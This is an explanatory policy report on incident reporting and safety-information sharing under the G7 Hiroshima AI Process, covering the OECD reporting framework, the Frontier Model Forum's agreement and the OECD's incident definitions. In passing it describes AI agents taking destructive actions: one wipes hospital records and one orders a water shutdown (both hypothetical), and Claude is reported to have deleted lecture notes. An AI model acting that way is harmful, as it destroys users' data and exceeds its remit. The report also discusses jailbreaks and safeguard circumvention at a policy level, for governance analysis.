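# Information sharing and incident reporting under Principle 4 of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

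## What Principle 4 asks for and how it is monitored

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the G7 governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) to agree on how organizations should develop and use the most advanced AI systems. G7 leaders launched it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October, the group published eleven guiding principles and a Code of Conduct that turns them into more detailed actions. Both documents are voluntary. Principle 4 concerns what developers tell others about the dangers of their systems and about things that have gone wrong. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has run the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organizations describe how they follow the Code.

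### Sharing and reporting

Principle 4 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is one sentence with a short explanation. Organizations should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The principle covers both sharing information and reporting incidents, which work quite differently.

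*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the clearest account of how information sharing differs from incident reporting. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The paper defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions and is meant to support collective learning and prevention. The paper defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Reports are made within a set period after the incident and typically go one way, from company to regulator.

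By that standard, Principle 4 covers a good deal of sharing but almost no reporting. It designates no authority to receive reports, sets no test for which incidents qualify, and gives no deadline for reporting. The source of the definitions matters, because the Forum's members are among the companies that a reporting duty would bind, and the Forum also warns against sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. But the distinction is still sound. Companies that share knowledge of a weakness need to trust one another with it, while a regulator who wants to know how often AI systems cause harm needs to hear of every case above some threshold, including those a company would rather not disclose.

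### What the text covers

The guiding principles as a whole apply to "all AI actors", from designers to users, and the organizations may be companies, universities, civil society groups or public bodies. Principle 4 is narrower. It centers on exchange "among organizations developing advanced AI systems", and the words "including with" bring in everyone else. This wording allows two readings. Governments and academics may be full partners in the exchange, or developers may share with one another and include outsiders when it suits them. Under the second reading, a company that shared its findings only with rival developers could fairly claim to be following the principle. Principle 4 also asks organizations only to "work towards" reporting, which they can do for years without reporting anything.

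The explanatory text gives a non-exhaustive list of four kinds of information. Evaluation reports give the results of tests on a model, such as how much it can help with a cyberattack. Information on security and safety risks is the broadest item and could cover anything from a stolen password to a flaw in a whole family of models. Dangerous capabilities are included whether or not the developer intended them. The fourth item is attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to make a model ignore its restrictions. Elsewhere in the document, "AI actors" are the people and organizations to whom the principles apply, so this item most naturally covers a person who tricks a model. A model that circumvents its own restrictions would have to count as a dangerous unintended capability.

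The list does not include incidents. Principle 4 calls for both information sharing and incident reporting, but the G7 elaborated only on the first. An attempted jailbreak comes close to an incident because it is an event. Still, a developer could supply all four kinds of information without telling anyone that its system had hurt somebody.

Principle 4 asks organizations to share this information "as appropriate". This qualifier is reasonable, because a full account of a jailbreak also shows others how to carry it out, and a developer should not hand an evaluation of its model's help with pathogens to everyone who asks. However, the G7 named nobody to judge what is appropriate, so the decision falls to the organization that holds the information, even though disclosure might embarrass it.

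The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the text of Principle 4 as Action 4 and adds four short paragraphs. Organizations should establish or join mechanisms for developing and adopting shared safety standards, tools and best practices. They should document their systems and be open about them throughout the lifecycle, particularly where a system causes significant risks to safety and society. They should work with other organizations to report relevant information to the public, and share it with the relevant public authorities, again "as appropriate". This reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights.

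This goes further than the principle, and it includes the general public as an audience for the first time. An outsider can also check whether a developer has joined a mechanism, but can hardly check whether it is working towards one. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is an obvious candidate for such a mechanism. The sentence on intellectual property, however, could limit what developers share. Intellectual property is the only interest that the G7 singled out for protection in Action 4, and it will often belong to the developer.

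Neither document defines an incident, sets a level of harm above which an organization should report, names an office to receive reports, or sets a deadline or a penalty for not reporting. Suppose a developer learns that an AI agent built on its model has wiped a hospital's records. It might tell a regulator the next day, tell other developers the next year, or tell nobody because it judges disclosure inappropriate. In each case, nobody could show from Action 4 that it had broken the Code. The G7 acknowledged that the actions were provisional, calling on organizations to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The binding incident-reporting duties in the EU's AI Act are one example of such an approach.

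Under Principle 2, which covers work inside the organization, the G7 asks developers to monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, to deal with what they find, and to keep appropriate documentation of "reported incidents". These reports come from users and outside researchers, and in the Code the G7 suggests encouraging them with bounties, contests and prizes. If a user reports a jailbreak, the developer can record the complaint and fix the flaw under Principle 2 without telling anyone outside the company. Under Principle 4, warning competitors about the technique would be information sharing, and notifying a ministry that a criminal has used it to do damage would be incident reporting.

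### How the reporting framework works

The G7 promised monitoring tools for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) from the start. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to developing monitoring mechanisms with the OECD's support. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework in February 2025.

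An organization first fills in an online questionnaire. Its home country must belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental group, or adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excludes organizations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bogen and colleagues. The OECD's rules require the organization to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and repeat the exercise at least every 12 months. OECD staff then check that the organization comes from an eligible country, that it answered every question and that its links open, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the submission in full and lists the organization, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand".

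Removal from that list is the only penalty. An organization can be removed for missing the annual renewal, or if someone finds that it acted inconsistently with its own report. The OECD may privately ask for supporting information, but its staff do not verify what organizations write, so a journalist, a competitor or a former employee would most likely have to discover the inconsistency.

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD tied four of the sections to Action 4. But several of the questions on incidents concern the inward flow that Principle 2 describes. These cover whether the organization uses incident reports, including those of other organizations, to identify risks, whether a diverse set of outsiders can report vulnerabilities and incidents to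 it, whether it rewards them for doing so, and whether it keeps a record of the steps it took in response.

Three questions concern information about risks and incidents that leaves the organization:

- how it shares the outcome of its risk evaluations with other organizations, governments, civil society and academia;
- how it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse;
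- whether and how it shares information about incidents with relevant stakeholders, and whether it reports such information publicly.

None of the 39 questions requires an organization to report incidents, so it need not state how many it had, what happened in them or whom it told. The framework collects descriptions of practice, and a company that had twenty serious accidents could submit the same report as a company that had none, if their policies were the same. The OECD also tells organizations to leave out confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive information, because it publishes submissions without screening or redacting them. This excludes much of what Principle 4 covers, such as vulnerabilities that have not yet been repaired.

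### The first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Its analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, draws on 20 of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported, as did a Romanian micro-enterprise and a Korean preparatory school, but Meta did not. On Principle 4, the OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes incident response plans and collaboration within the industry as growing and engagement with civil society as less developed. Firms that sell to other businesses disclose through their contracts. This reaches their customers, a much narrower audience than the industry, governments, civil society and academia that the G7 had in mind.

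The individual answers are uneven. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long and consists mostly of pointers to the company's Transparency Hub website. Anthropic answered "yes" to the question on using incident reports. When asked how it records its response to incidents and how it shares information about them, it named sections of the Hub. The one concrete fact it added was that it had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. Readers cannot tell from the report itself whether Anthropic reports incidents publicly, although the OECD explicitly asked.

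OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long as Anthropic's. Anthropic answered the opening question, on how it classifies risks, by referring readers elsewhere. OpenAI explained that it tracks several categories of risk, scores its models on them, and requires safeguards for a "High" score. A longer report does not necessarily explain how a company handles incidents, though. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the advocacy group's index of AI companies' safety practices, listed "No information found" for OpenAI's serious incident reporting frameworks. OpenAI may well have had such a framework that the index's reviewers could not find.

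TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked multiple sections "not applicable", saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Bogen and colleagues found this unevenness throughout the 24 reports they reviewed. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with Microsoft's the longest. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, meaning organizations that put AI systems to use. A customer or researcher comparing how two companies handle incidents would often find that they had answered different questions.

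A more serious problem was that the reports were hard to verify. Most organizations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described testing programs but rarely gave figures that would show whether the programs worked. The questionnaire was partly responsible, since many questions had the form "Does your organization do X?" and so encouraged bare assurances. Bogen and colleagues also noted that the developers of the largest models may end up giving less detail, even though they face the most scrutiny and have the most capacity to provide it. These companies can instead refer readers to policy documents that they publish and revise at their own discretion, so a page linked in an April 2025 report may have changed since.

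The study surveyed 110 people recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so its respondents are not a representative sample of the field. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. But the study's criticisms of the reports are based on public documents, and Anthropic's answers support those criticisms.

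### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a revised questionnaire, which it described as simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized enterprises especially in mind (OECD, 2026). The questionnaire distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. Incident management remains part of one of the seven themes.

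These changes address much of the complaint about comparability. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions and separate guidance for different roles. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD post of 1 December 2026, already shows the benefit. Of 31 reporting organizations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and systems the model can reach as well as the model itself. Drawing such figures from the first round would have taken a lot of guesswork.

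They remain counts of what organizations wrote about themselves. The OECD still does not verify submissions, and none of the main changes it announced at the launch concerns verification. Bogen and colleagues had wanted organizations to disclose whether anyone had independently audited parts of their reports, who did the audit and what they found. They had also suggested tying updates to major changes, including a "major incident", instead of a fixed cycle. Of all the proposals, this one would have brought the framework closest to incident reporting, because an event would have triggered a disclosure. The OECD kept rolling submission with annual updates.

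The new version is closer to binding law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared it with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the comparison showed that 80% of the new questions refer to matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those show strong or partial alignment. A company can therefore reuse evidence from its EU compliance work in its Hiroshima report, but it cannot treat the report as compliance, as the OECD's disclaimer explicitly states.

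More than 50 organizations had pledged by the end of May to complete the new questionnaire. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Anthropic were among those that reported, though Anthropic was not on the May list of pledges. Google very probably reported too, because the OECD's list has an American entry dated 2 October with no name in its text, and Google's 2025 report is listed the same way. Only about twenty of the organizations on the May list had a new report online by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that did not.

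The OECD has not published its full review of the second round. In May it encouraged organizations to submit by 1 September 2026 to be included. By 23 November the cut-off had moved to 15 January 2027, with the analytical report to follow.

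## How developers share safety information in confidence

Because the OECD publishes completed questionnaires in full, developers need a private channel to warn one another about unrepaired flaws in their models. The most prominent such channel is the agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The agreement covers only the information-sharing half of Principle 4. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

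### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that all six are party to the agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), to join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Employees of the six companies, most of them in policy roles, make up the board.

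The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) limits voluntary sharing among members to three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The categories overlap heavily with the G7's list, but the Forum confines them to major risks to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm would probably fall outside them.

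Companies may use the information they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026: threat detection, safety-related model development, planning for incidents, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. If one member discovers a way around its model's restrictions and tells the others, they may test their own models for the same weakness, train them to resist it, and watch for people trying it. They may not use a member's description of a dangerous new capability to build a competing product.

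The nine purposes do not include warning a government, an outside researcher or the public. Under the published terms, a company that learned from a rival about a serious danger could improve its own defenses but would have no stated permission to pass the warning on. The agreement may contain an exception for this, but its full text is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, likewise argues that an outsider cannot tell how the Forum will enforce the agreement, if at all.

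The Forum also describes its safeguards only in general terms. It has built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not publicly explained who inside each company sees the shared material or what happens to a member that misuses it.

Most of the parties that Principle 4 names are not in the arrangement. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any startup, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026). Governments, academics and civil society groups are also outside it, although many developers brief the US government separately. A university group could not join, because it does not develop or deploy frontier models at scale. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was exploring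 doing so with governments.

### What the first year achieved

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. By May, it credited the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

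The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders do not know how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them, or whether one or two companies supplied nearly all of them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum has since explained the permitted uses, but outsiders cannot confirm any of the improvements from what it has published.

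The best outside evidence concerns "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). So competitors do share useful information through the Forum. But distillation threatens the members' own business, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share a failure that embarrassed them. Even on distillation, members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Meserole's testimony as reported by Just Security.

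The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from November 2026, presents a common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It is open for public comment until 21 December. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, a developer could tell the public how bad a failure was without explaining how to reproduce it.

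Outside the Forum, practice varies by company. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed protections above a set level. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share information with authorities about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta, and no public evidence that xAI, Musk's AI company at the time, systematically shared incident data with industry partners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published accounts of how people had misused their models. These accounts reach everyone named in Principle 4, but each company chooses which cases to include.

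### What secrecy protects and who loses by it

Action 4's clause on intellectual property reflects a fair worry about trade secrets, since a full account of why a model failed may reveal how the company trained it. When a US bill proposed audits and data-sharing duties, the industry group NetChoice objected that they could endanger "trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that may be critical for learning from failures. Withholding information in this way hurts independent researchers and the businesses that build on the model. Still, a company can usually disclose that a safeguard failed, and what harm followed, without revealing its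 training methods.

Competition law protects customers by restricting what information rivals can share, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or raise prices. But these restrictions may also keep companies silent about a danger they could have dealt with together, which leaves the public at risk. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and official advice on a particular plan often takes months, according to Just Security. The uncertainty may be even harder for startups, which have fewer lawyers.

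In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to remove this obstacle. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies accused of an antitrust violation could defend themselves by proving that they exchanged information in good faith and exclusively to address a listed AI security risk. Recipients would need internal controls against other uses of the information, and the defense would not cover price-fixing or exchanges of price information. Just Security's article supports the bill and discloses that its authors' organization gave the sponsors input. The listed risks include weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control, but the defense would not apply to companies sharing information about chatbots that harm vulnerable users.

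A second clause would let companies jointly delay developing or releasing a model after notifying the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice confidential. Joint delay is far more contentious than sharing. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who were asked about coordinated slowdowns opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These objections mostly concern agreements to slow down. Only the clause on sharing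 is needed for Principle 4, and Congress could pass it alone.

Legal liability gives companies a more self-interested reason to stay silent. A company that writes down what went wrong creates evidence against itself, and if it withholds the record, the people its system injured lose the proof they need. Wei and Heim cite research showing that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. Companies that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records, which is arguably worse because then even they cannot learn from the failure later.

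To trace an attacker across several services, companies would want to compare account details, network origins and prompts, but the same kinds of data from other users include private conversations. Withholding this data protects those users but deprives security teams at other companies, and anyone investigating how a chatbot contributed to a death, of useful information. Just Security reported that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing hashed prompts. Hashing turns a text into a code, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. With ordinary hashing, though, an attacker can avoid a match by changing a word. The Forum's public descriptions of its safeguards mention intellectual property and antitrust law but not users' privacy.

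The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help attackers, because publishing them endangers people who had no say in the decision. But secrecy also keeps those details from outside developers, whose models may have the same weakness, and from researchers who might have found a remedy. The Forum has proposed three tiers for the results of tests that measure how much a model knows about dangerous biology: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. How well this works depends largely on who picks the experts.

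### What other industries did

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems in terms of seven design choices, which also help classify the Forum's agreement.

| Design choice | Options | The Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
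| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Six companies, to one another |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard, through a near miss, to actual harm | Mostly flaws, dangerous capabilities and attempted attacks |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Not public whether members see who contributed |
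| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing among members |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975, combines these choices. It lets people who work in US aviation report hazards and mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, involved the industry early in the design and handed the running of the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports and has provided information that no other source had. Mandatory reporting continues alongside it. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can tell NASA in confidence, but an airline must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA.

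Railroads tried to copy aviation's reporting system and largely failed. NASA also runs the railroad system and promises confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI will follow aviation, because developers compete fiercely, their systems cause harm in many different industries, and they have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

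Like the aviation system, the Forum's agreement is voluntary and meant for learning. But NASA is independent of the airlines, whereas the Forum's board consists of employees of the companies that share the information. Confidentiality in aviation also protects individuals, who may report things their employers would rather not disclose. Nothing the Forum has published suggests that an engineer at a member company could use its channel without the company's approval.

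Evidence from other industries supports protecting people who report incidents. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Anonymity helps those who fear reprisals, though it can make follow-up impossible. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, account for most of the incidents people can learn from. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and under 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim found agreement in the literature they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

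The industries generally relied on mandatory reporting for severe harm. One study found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms took more care. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting systems against their benefits. They concentrated on safety and rights incidents, so their findings apply less directly to the Forum's agreement, which focuses heavily on security.

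### The dispute over reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to tie reporting duties to specific thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to pick out from trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report differently. It wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, and it fears that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Meserole also urged policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify when information volunteered to the government could become public.

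Some of these claims are well supported. Wei and Heim also conclude that thresholds must be clear and that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which are duplicates.

But a reporting duty can be precise without being narrow. Some state laws clearly exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches. Vague rules also fail, as when car manufacturers exploited unclear requirements to avoid handing over documents about defects. The evidence supports clear definitions but gives little reason to cover fewer events. A simple way to address the worry about deadlines is to require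 a short first notice soon after discovery and let the company add its analysis later.

The Forum's argument about sharing is right if it means that warning other developers of a weakness should not itself count as a reportable event, but sharing information first should not exempt a company from a duty to report. Aviation avoids this problem because an accident must be reported regardless of what anyone has told NASA. Governments could apply the same rule to AI without discouraging companies from warning one another.

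The Forum's members would bear many of these duties, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Its brief advises governments to consult the companies that must report, which is ordinary regulatory practice, but does not call for the same consultation with people harmed by AI or with outside researchers. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

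The best argument for wider disclosure is that developers do not see everything. Sources of pesticide poisoning reports include farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centers. With AI, a hospital or a customer may notice harm that never appears in the developer's records, and six companies pooling what they know would still miss it. Researchers and users therefore need ways to report harm and access to what others have reported.

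A confidential channel for reporting incidents to governments could favor big companies, unless the government passed on the lessons to everyone else. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that only big companies had read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models, which was unpublished at the time. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

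## What counts as an AI incident and how the OECD records it

A government has to decide what an incident is before it can ask for incident reports or share lessons from them. The G7 did not define the term in Principle 4. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (May 2024), a policy paper by Perset and Aranda, provides draft definitions based on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The OECD still uses the paper's definitions of incident and hazard unchanged.

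### The definitions

The OECD distinguishes its terms by whether harm has happened or only could happen, and by how severe the harm is.

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD lists four kinds of harm and sets a higher threshold in each for a serious AI incident.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
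|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or other harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach |
| Property, communities or the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

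An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

These categories are broader than their names suggest. Harm to mental health counts as harm to health, disinformation as a violation of rights, and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. Disruption to infrastructure, however, must be irreversible to count as a serious incident, so a week-long power cut would qualify only if it also killed somebody or did serious harm of another kind. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

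### Three invented cases

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. The system places a woman with sepsis near the bottom, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the woman loses her leg because of the delay. This is a serious AI incident because she suffered serious harm to her health.

The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards. For example, if an AI agent running a small town's water supply orders the pumps to shut down for no good reason and an engineer cancels the order in time, the event is an AI hazard.

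Finally, a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. Nobody has been hurt, but the ability is a serious AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to deaths.

The hospital case is easy to classify, but it is hard to say how far the AI system caused the harm, because the nurse could have overruled it and, with more staff on duty, a doctor might have seen the patient anyway. The word "indirectly" rightly covers such cases, but the OECD sets no limit on how long the chain of causes can be. Its public database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), gives the label "incident" to a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs while outsourcing work and adopting more AI. In February 2026 it gave the same label to the dismissal of an Italian graphic designer whose job AI tools had made redundant, although a court in Rome had just ruled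 the dismissal lawful. Losing a job is a harm, but it is hard to classify a lawful dismissal as a breach of labor law.

The classification of the laboratory case depends on how an assessor interprets "plausibly". The OECD sets no minimum probability for the harm and no period within which it would have to occur. An attacker would still need access to the model, the materials and some practical skill. The danger largely disappears if the developer deletes the model. If the developer releases it with safeguards, whether harm is plausible depends on how good the safeguards are. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree without either misreading the definition.

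Suppose a criminal had tricked the water agent into ordering the shutdown. The event would still be a hazard, because the OECD's definition of use includes intentional misuse. This makes sense for a record of danger, since the town would have lost its water either way. But the utility would need to keep intruders out rather than fix the agent, so a total that combines both kinds of event is a poor measure of whether AI systems are becoming more reliable.

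Developing a system can also cause harm before anyone uses it. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. Infringement would be an incident, while a model's ability to help make a virus would be only a hazard. This is consistent, because actual harm and severity are separate tests, but a count of incidents alone would include the infringement and leave out the model's ability to help make a virus.

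### Broad and narrow definitions

The best argument for a broad definition is that nobody knows in advance which events will matter. Much of what other industries learn from incident reports comes from near misses, and the engineer's cancelled shutdown might reveal a flaw that affects every utility using the same agent. Small harms can also add up to a serious incident, but investigators will see this only if someone has recorded them. A definition limited to physical injury would leave out discrimination, sexual deepfakes and most fraud.

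Countries can benefit from shared definitions even if they don't all use the same ones. The British industry group techUK welcomed the OECD's paper because agreed definitions allow consistent governance of AI's risks. A country that requires reports only of serious incidents could still compare its figures with those of a country that also collects reports of hazards.

One argument for a narrow definition is that every report takes work to write and read. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that trivial reports could hide serious ones also applies here. A broad definition can also make the word "incident" nearly meaningless. AIM applies it both to a university barring two German students from retaking exams because they had used AI and to deadly drone attacks.

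Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. A public database can be broad, because a doubtful entry wastes only a minute of a reader's time. A legal duty with penalties should not depend on what a company's lawyers find plausible. The OECD could also tighten "hazard" and still include near misses by requiring that something specific has happened or that someone has found a specific flaw or capability. The water and laboratory cases would still count as hazards, but a politician's general warning about AI would not.

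### How AIM works

AIM began in 2023 and builds its records from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". AIM takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that are tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.

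Two OpenAI language models then sort the events. GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles are labelled as hazards, the event becomes a hazard even if GPT-4o first classified it as an incident.

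Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the title, summary and details such as the country and type of harm. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them. AIM publishes the result with a short explanation of the label, marked as AI-generated.

This process runs every day and adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long court case could produce several entries. The published method includes no human review of entries, and the OECD does not verify the underlying news reports.

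The OECD's monitor, AIM, applies the labels "incident" and "hazard" inconsistently. In February 2026, it labelled Ford's recall of about 4.4 million vehicles an incident because a software defect raised the risk of accidents. The entry mentions no accident, so the recall is a hazard under the OECD's own definition. Two entries from the same day cover South Korea's campaign against AI-generated fake news before its local elections, but one is labelled a hazard and the other an incident. AIM also treats announcements as hazards. In September, it gave that label to a public commitment by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development for safety.

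The OECD plans to let people submit incidents and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. At the start of December 2026 it was still developing the submission process, so AIM remained a record of what the media had reported.

### What the numbers count

On 12 November 2026, AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 13,664 in late February. That is roughly 20 new entries a day. The OECD's methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average.

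Each entry is one incident or hazard, no matter how many articles cover it or how many people it affects. When New York authorities shut down 12 websites with deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, AIM recorded one incident. It also recorded one incident when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

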